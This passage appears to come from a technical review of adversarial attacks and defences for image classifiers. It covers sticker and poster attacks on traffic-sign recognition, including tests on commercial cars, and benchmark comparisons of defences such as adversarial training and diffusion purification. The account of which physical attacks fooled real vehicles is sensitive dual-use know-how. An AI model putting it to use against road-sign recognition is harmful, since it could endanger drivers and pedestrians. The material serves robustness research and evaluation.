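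A digital attacker changes the image after rescaling and can set each of its 3,072 colour values separately. For the smallest signs, the camera recorded only 675 values, so the attacker can add patterns finer than the camera could have captured. In this respect, the digital test is harsher than a real attack.

Classifying these images is easier in another respect, because someone has already found the sign and cropped the image around it, whereas a car has to find the sign in a full camera frame. The images' low resolution also makes it hard to print a convincing fake from them. *DARTS* (2018) trained its classifiers on 32-by-32 images but used 22 separate high-resolution pictures to make realistic fake signs.

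### Stickers and perturbation budgets

FGSM with a budget of 0.1 changes all 3,072 values by up to 0.1, which gives an $L_2$ length of at most 5.5. A black sticker on white paint that covers 5% of the image changes about 51 pixels, or 153 values, by as much as 1, which gives an $L_2$ length of up to about 12.4. The largest change to a single value is ten times the FGSM budget. A defence that withstands every change of up to 0.1 could therefore still fail against the sticker.

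The FGSM perturbation would be hard to put on a real sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, give several reasons. A camera may not register such small changes, and a printer can't reproduce every colour exactly. The attacker doesn't control the background, and the viewing distance and angle change as the car approaches.

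Their attack, RP2, designs one sticker pattern $\delta$ to work in many photographs of the same sign:

$$\min_\delta \; \lambda\|M\cdot\delta\|_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\left[J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\, y^*\big)\right].$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the sticker may go and 0 elsewhere. NPS is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot produce. The last term is the average loss for the attacker's chosen label $y^*$, so lowering it makes the classifier more likely to give that label. The photographs $x_i$ show the sign at different distances, angles and light levels, and some have artificial changes. $T_i$ rotates and resizes the pattern to fit the sign in each photograph.

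Eykholt and colleagues chose where to put the stickers by first letting the attack alter the whole sign, with an $L_1$ penalty that concentrated the changes in a few places. They then put the mask over those places and computed the pattern again.

"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" tests attacks on two classifiers, made with full knowledge of their weights. LISA-CNN was trained on 17 kinds of US sign and was 91% accurate on its test set. GTSRB-CNN was trained on the German benchmark, with US stop signs in place of the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate. The stationary tests used photographs of each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The drive-by tests used every tenth frame of video filmed from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour.

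Share of images in which the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label (%):

| Classifier | Change to the sign | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Poster covering a stop sign | 100 | 100 |
| LISA-CNN | Graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign | 66.67 | – |
| LISA-CNN | Black and white stickers on a stop sign | 100 | 84.8 |
| LISA-CNN | Poster with an altered arrow on a right-turn sign | 73.33 | – |
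| GTSRB-CNN | Black and white stickers on a stop sign | 80 | 87.5 |

GTSRB-CNN had correctly labelled 99.4% of 181 photographs of unaltered stop signs. With the stickers on, it labelled the stop sign correctly from only two of the 15 positions. It labelled the sign as a speed limit of 80, the attack's target, from 12 positions and as "keep right" from the remaining one.

The experiments show that physical attacks are possible, but the success rates are rough. They come from a few signs and short videos, and the researchers cropped every image by hand to match the photographs used to design the attack. When they cropped the images less carefully, the stickers produced the intended label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, although GTSRB-CNN still gave a wrong answer every time.

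### Attacks on commercial cars

Car manufacturers do not publish their networks' weights, so attackers usually have to rely on attacks transferring from other models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested RP2 and two other attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. The attacks were meant to hide a stop sign or a 25-mile-per-hour limit sign from the car. The researchers computed each attack on two public sign detectors, printed the results and drove the cars past the printouts three times at 5 miles per hour.

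Of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks themselves, but their versions worked about as well as the originals or better on academic detectors, so poor copying is unlikely to explain the low success rate. The other two combinations hid the stop sign from one of the cars on every run, so a low average doesn't mean that every car is safe.

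Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is part of the explanation. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after it had been visible for just one second. They stored it for at least a minute after the researchers hid it, and cleared it only after driving past its position. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that makes the car detect a false sign needs to work only once.

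Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance succeeds overall with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. A false sign that works only 10% of the time at each chance succeeds overall with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. Real frames are not independent, but a hiding attack must still work at every chance, while a false sign needs to work only once. Memory can't explain all the failed attacks, because the one car that did not remember signs also resisted every attack, and the car fooled by two attacks did remember signs.

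In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested false signs made with their method, DiffSign. It uses a diffusion model to generate pictures that a detector classifies as a sign but people usually do not. They printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them from up to 30 metres away at several angles.

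Share of video frames in which the detector saw the false sign (%):

| False sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4 | 74.7 | 47.8 |
| Speed limit of 5 km/h | 97.7 | 98.8 | 96.6 |

The overall average was 83.3%. The attackers had designed the posters using the same type of detector, YOLO v5, but the stop-sign poster also fooled six other detectors in 64% to 100% of frames. On two commercial cars, whose networks the attackers could not inspect, the posters succeeded in 97% of drives. One car displayed a false speed limit and the other a false warning about children crossing.

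The DiffSign posters were less convincing as everyday objects. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought the images showed a real sign, and 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

The 97% and the 6.67% are not directly comparable, because the attacks and the test conditions differed, but memory would produce a gap in the same direction. Ma and colleagues note that, with memory, even the night-time stop-sign poster could succeed on every approach, although the detector saw a stop sign in fewer than half the frames.

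### GAN-based defences and traffic signs

A paper on a GAN-based defence may cite road signs as a reason for concern without testing on them. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) mentions a stop sign misread as a speed limit, but tests its system on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. The system tries to detect attacks by using a GAN discriminator to sort images into clean ones and five types of attack. It then makes ten randomly altered copies of each image and checks whether a classifier's answers stay the same.

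Its detection accuracy was 95.3% for FGSM, 93.0% for PGD and 89.2% for patches, which change a small area of the image as a sticker does. These figures measure how well it detects attacks, so they are not comparable with the Minimax Defense's 94%. Boughdiri and colleagues write that physical attacks and new attacks adapted to the system remain a risk.

AEGIS would also need changes before it could work on road signs. Some of its altered copies are mirror images, and it treats a changed answer as evidence of an attack. Mirroring a photograph of a bird doesn't change what it shows, but mirroring a "turn right" sign turns it into a "turn left" sign. *DARTS* used such flips to create extra training images for the opposite class. If a classifier read both versions correctly, AEGIS would therefore treat the change in its answer as evidence of an attack.

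### What 94% means to the operator of a vehicle

The Minimax Defense's accuracy of 94.57% under DeepFool amounts to 686 errors in 12,630 images. An operator also needs to know how those errors are spread over the 421 signs, which the published accuracy doesn't show. They could all come from 23 signs that the system misread in nearly every image, or they could include at least one error on every sign in the test set. The second pattern might do no harm in a car that takes a majority vote over many frames, but it could mean a false reading at every sign in a car that stores a sign after a brief detection.

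The figure does not cover posters like DiffSign's. The correct answer for such a poster is "no sign", but every image in the benchmark shows one of 43 signs, and the classifier must choose one of them. Such a poster also has no original sign from which to measure a perturbation.

Most signs that a car passes have not been attacked, so accuracy on clean images matters too. Lindqvist and Izmailov's ordinary classifier was 96.97% accurate on clean images (about 383 errors), while the best entry on the Institut für Neuroinformatik's leaderboard is 99.71% accurate (about 37 errors). If the defended system's unpublished clean accuracy is close to its 94.57% under DeepFool, the defence would raise the error rate on unattacked signs from about 3% to more than 5%.

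The 94% shows that the system correctly classified most of one particular set of altered image files. To estimate the risk on a road, an operator would have to test the whole recognition system, including the camera and any memory, and count failures per approach to a sign. The tests would need to use printed attacks designed for that system, viewed from different distances and angles, by day and at night.

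## How does training against a generator compare with the strongest defences?

Researchers most often compare defences on CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. RobustBench, the public leaderboard, ranks networks by accuracy under AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust networks on the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 list, with an average accuracy of 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under attack. The newest entries dated from 2024, and the best network was 93.6% accurate on clean images and 75.28% under attack. L2L-DA, which Jang and colleagues trained against a generator, was 34.95% accurate under AutoAttack, but its network was far smaller.

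### The current record

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a very large network that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, then raised this to a record 75.28% without further training.

MeanSparse replaces a value passed between the network's layers with that value's average over the training images if the two are close. Perturbations that only move a value around while it stays close to the average then have no effect. Clean accuracy falls only from 93.68% to 93.63%.

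A constant has a gradient of zero, so MeanSparse also masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. They used a smaller network, ResNet-18, to check whether the masking only made the network look more robust. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, MeanSparse raised accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%. Under an attack designed to avoid the blocked values, accuracy was 53.56%, compared with 51.56% for the unmodified network. Some of the gain therefore seems real. But they ran this second attack only on the small network, so MeanSparse's 75.28% is less certain than the 73.71% of the model it was added to.

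Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, add random noise to each image, smooth it with a filter that preserves edges, and train the classifier adversarially on the result. They report that this defence ranks second under AutoAttack and takes about 35% of the computation needed to train the leading defences. However, standard AutoAttack overstates the robustness of a randomised defence. On a small network, the filter raised accuracy from 58.28% to 67.24%, but only to 62.36% when the attack averaged its gradients over the noise.

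MNIST is not on the leaderboard, and it no longer separates good methods from mediocre ones. In Croce and Hein's retest, L2L-DA and PGD training were half a point apart, and the best classifier had a certified accuracy within a point of its accuracy under attack. Under the usual budget of 0.3, an attack can also lower a white pixel from 1 to no less than 0.7 and raise a black one from 0 to no more than 0.3, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 would undo any allowed change to a purely black-and-white digit. Real digits have some grey pixels at their edges, so rounding is an imperfect defence, but a network that learns something like it gains robustness that would not carry over to photographs.

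### What goes into a strong defence

The leading networks still use adversarial training with PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues took ten PGD steps per image and used the TRADES loss,

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the network's list of class probabilities and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. In ordinary PGD training the loss is 0.51, which comes from the attacked image alone. In TRADES, the clean image contributes 0.11 and the disagreement between the two answers contributes 0.226 times $\beta$. With $\beta = 5$, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, that is 1.13. A higher $\beta$ puts more weight on consistent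 answers and less on clean accuracy.

The choice of loss explains little of the record accuracy. In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), TRADES beat PGD training by 1.5 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100. The gap on CIFAR-10 between the record and the 51.84% scored by a well-tuned PGD-trained Wide ResNet in *ExGrad* (2026) is much larger. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from larger networks and more data.

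The record network, WRN-94-16, has about 365 million weights, judging from the sizes of slightly shallower networks of the same width. It processed 500 million training images, counting repeats, which is 100 times as many as Jiang and colleagues' L2L classifiers processed in 100 passes through CIFAR-10. One in eight was a real photograph, so each of the 50,000 photographs was used about 1,250 times. Diffusion models generated the rest, which included about 300 million different images.

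Even real photographs were almost unnecessary for training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network entirely on synthetic images, and it scored 71.7% under AutoAttack and 93.27% on clean photographs. The diffusion model that generated those images had learned from real CIFAR-10 images, so the network still got information from them indirectly.

Extra images help because robustness generalises poorly. Amini and colleagues attacked an earlier leading network with APGD and measured 93.44% accuracy on training images but only 73.87% on test images. Liu and Hsieh had noticed a similar gap in 2018, and their *Rob-GAN* used a GAN to supply more training images. The strongest defences have since used generative models for the same purpose, while using PGD to find the perturbations.

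### What would more computation buy?

Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard rose from 44% with Mądry and colleagues' PGD training to 71% with the best network of 2023. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) examined how long computing power could sustain such gains. They found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

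Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas to the results of training many networks on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality. With perfect synthetic images, one of these formulas is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited amount of both.

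For one good image generator, the fitted formula predicts a loss of 0.61 after $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, about 7,000 times the computation used to train the record network. With unlimited computation, the predicted loss would fall only to 0.56, or to 0.48 if the synthetic images were also perfect. Beyond a certain point, a better image generator would therefore help more than a bigger training run.

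The formulas also showed that earlier networks had used computation inefficiently. A network less than a third the size of a previous record-holder scored 71.59%, about a point more, using the same amount of computation. But the predicted accuracy levels off near 90%, and reaching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. This estimate suggests that waiting for faster computers is a poor strategy, but it is very uncertain because it extrapolates almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the record run.

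Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record network. Assuming that people would classify all the other images correctly, the team estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%. They classed 727 of the images as invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like a different one. Without those images, the network's accuracy rose to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Three people from the research team are a small sample, but perfect accuracy at 8/255 is probably the wrong target.

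### Redrawing images with a diffusion model

Diffusion models have also taken over the job that GANs did in Defense-GAN, that of redrawing an image before classification. The best-known method, DiffPure, first mixes the image with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the attacker's perturbation should disappear with it. DiffPure adds 100 steps' worth of noise on CIFAR-10. In the usual schedule, $\bar\alpha_t$ is about 0.9 at that step, which gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.32 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. A budget of 8/255 is 0.063 on that scale, so the noise in a typical pixel is several times larger than the perturbation. Adding more noise would hide the perturbation better but also destroy more of the picture.

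The reported robustness fell as the attacks improved. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, collected evaluations of DiffPure at 8/255, all with a clean accuracy of about 90%:

| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40 |
| Method of DiffPure's developers | 71.29 |
| Method of a 2023 re-evaluation | 51.13 |
| Li and colleagues' PGD attack | 45.83 |

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) points out that many developers had treated BPDA as the strongest test. BPDA usually approximates the defence as leaving the image unchanged, which works well for JPEG compression because it alters a picture only slightly. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the approximation fails for diffusion purifiers because they make much larger changes, even to clean images. AutoAttack also works poorly against these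 purifiers, which *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes to gradients that vanish or explode over many steps, the memory needed to compute them, and the randomness of the defence.

Li and colleagues computed the full gradient and saved memory by recalculating intermediate values when needed. Their attack took 200 PGD steps and averaged each gradient over 20 random runs. With 100 denoising steps per run, this required 400,000 forward passes through the diffusion model per image, plus the backward passes. This much computation limited them to testing 512 images. Doubling the steps or random runs hardly changed the result, which suggests the attack had converged.

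Much of the remaining protection depends on the attacker not knowing the random noise in advance. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a test in which accuracy fell to 16.8% when the randomness was controlled. A defender may legitimately keep fresh random numbers secret, so 45.83% is the fairer figure for an ordinary white-box attack. In *TARO* (2026), DiffPure's accuracy was zero under an attack that makes smooth, natural-looking changes instead of keeping to a fixed pixel budget, so that result is not directly comparable with the others.

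An adaptive attack cut Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%. DiffPure has held up much better, but it still has no clear advantage over adversarial training. The PGD-trained Wide ResNet scored 51.84% under AutoAttack. DiffPure was tested with a different attack on a sample of images, so their scores can't be used to rank them. DiffPure's clean accuracy was about five points higher than the Wide ResNet's.

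ADBM, a purifier by Li and colleagues, learns to turn noised adversarial examples back into the clean originals. APE-GAN learned to do much the same, but without the added noise. ADBM raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 4.4 points over DiffPure.

Purification also adds processing time for every image, whereas joint training uses its generator only during training. Lin and colleagues found that one pass of a 200-step purifier took about 46 seconds on a web-shop page, while a four-step version took about one second and lost no more clean accuracy.

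### L2L against a better baseline

L2L allows the closest comparison between a generator-trained classifier and current PGD training, because *ExGrad* uses the same network (WRN-34-10), the same 20-step attack length and nearly the same budget.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255 (%):

| Training method | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, the baseline Jiang and colleagues quoted | 87.30 | 47.04 |
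| PGD, *ExGrad* | 85.74 | 55.21 |
| L2L, one gradient | 85.84 | 51.17 |
| L2L, two gradients | 85.35 | 54.32 |

L2L's lead of four to seven points disappears against the better baseline. PGD training and two-gradient L2L then differ by less than a point, which is too little to rank them because the attacks used different step sizes and Jiang and colleagues reported the worst of five runs. The PGD-trained network lost another 3.4 points under AutoAttack, and there is no AutoAttack result for L2L.

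Wang and Yu's wide jointly trained network trails both, scoring 49.55% even though it was attacked with only ten PGD steps. Baytaş and Deb's noise-fed method scored higher than anything in the table under 20-step PGD, but its accuracy was much lower under a long CW attack, so the PGD score is a poor basis for ranking it.

### Is a generator faster?

The best evidence that training against a generator can be fast comes from L2L with one gradient, which took 47% as long as PGD training. L2L's main competitor today is fast adversarial training, which uses a single FGSM-like step and no second network.

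Plain FGSM training has a serious flaw called catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, the network suddenly loses resistance to many-step attacks but still resists the one-step attack it trains on. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded a fall in accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data. Weights saved every 25 batches show that the collapse took about 75 batches.

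Clean accuracy rose as robustness collapsed, and the training loss barely reflected the collapse. Moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% or more of the robustness. The loss therefore did little to steer gradient descent back toward the robust weights. A weak test would also have missed the collapse, since accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%.

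The running average of the weights stayed robust for much longer. Pan therefore checks accuracy under PGD after every pass and resets the weights to their average if accuracy drops too far. The reset isn't enough for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too, so Pan also penalises differences between the network's clean and attacked outputs. On CIFAR-10, none of the four runs with the reset collapsed, compared with half of those without it. A ResNet-18 trained with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

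That is close to the 51.84% of the much larger PGD-trained WRN-34-10. On CIFAR-100, Pan's method slightly beat a many-step method at roughly half the cost, which is about the same saving as L2L's. Other one-step methods save more. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* compares several on CIFAR-100 with WRN-34-10:

| Training method | Attack steps | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
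| N-FGSM | 1 | 58.85 | 25.34 | 3.48 |
| FGSM-PGI | 1 | 61.95 | 25.80 | 5.86 |
| FGSM-CKPT | 1 | 60.66 | 3.16 | 8.21 |
| PGD | 10 | 58.56 | 25.70 | 24.20 |
| TRADES | 10 | 61.14 | 27.17 | 40.54 |

N-FGSM, which adds random noise before its single step, came within 0.4 points of PGD training in a seventh of the time. Some of the time saved must come from a shorter training schedule, because training without any attack took 4.9 hours. FGSM-CKPT shows that a one-step method can still fail badly.

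FGSM-PGI starts each search from perturbations found earlier in training. One of the main arguments for a generator was that it could reuse what worked before, and FGSM-PGI does this by storing perturbations, without training a second network.

L2L showed some stability, since even its worst run with one gradient per image stayed robust under PGD. But a generator alone does not prevent collapse, as the image-only version of L2L ended up much like a network after catastrophic overfitting.

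### Does a generator provide more varied attacks?

The strongest figures come from Baytaş and Deb's noise-fed generator on CIFAR-100, where their classifier scored 38.25% under 100-step CW and their PGD-trained baseline scored 22.87%. This lead looks less convincing beside RobustBench, where the 38 CIFAR-100 networks average 32.12% under AutoAttack at the same budget, even though many of them are larger or trained on extra data. The attacks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a score six points above that average from an ordinary training set should be tested with AutoAttack before anyone relies on it.

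L2L-DA, which rewards varied perturbations, did worse than PGD training on CIFAR-10. This was true under AutoAttack, where L2L-DA used a smaller network, and in Xiong and Hsieh's comparison, which used equal networks. Fast training gets some variety with much less computation by starting each one-step attack from fresh random noise.

Variety should matter most against attacks unlike those used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, attacks each network under the $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms because a network can score well under one and fail under another. Li and colleagues found that their diffusion purifier resisted unfamiliar attacks much better than adversarially trained networks did. Against such attacks, the evidence is currently stronger for diffusion purification than for training against a generator.

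### Does it preserve clean accuracy?

Training against a generator compares best with other defences on clean accuracy. Joint training lowered the clean accuracy of Wang and Yu's small network by only half a point. Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were, on average, 7.59 points less accurate on clean images. Training against Lee and colleagues' generator raised clean accuracy by almost three points, but its effect on robustness to many-step attacks is unknown.

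A network can easily keep most of its clean accuracy if it gains little robustness. On Wang and Yu's wide network, joint training raised clean accuracy above that of PGD training, but by less than it lowered accuracy under attack. A developer who expects few attacks might reasonably accept that trade-off.

Synthetic images from diffusion models have since improved both clean and robust accuracy. A WRN-70-16 trained with them was 93.26% accurate on clean photographs, about two points below Bunzel's estimate for an ordinary network of that design, and 73.45% accurate under APGD. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier and an ordinary one after both are trained, had the highest clean accuracy of the 98 networks, about 95.2%. Wang and Yu trained only on the original 50,000 photographs, so their results don't show whether joint training would still improve clean accuracy for a network also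 trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images.
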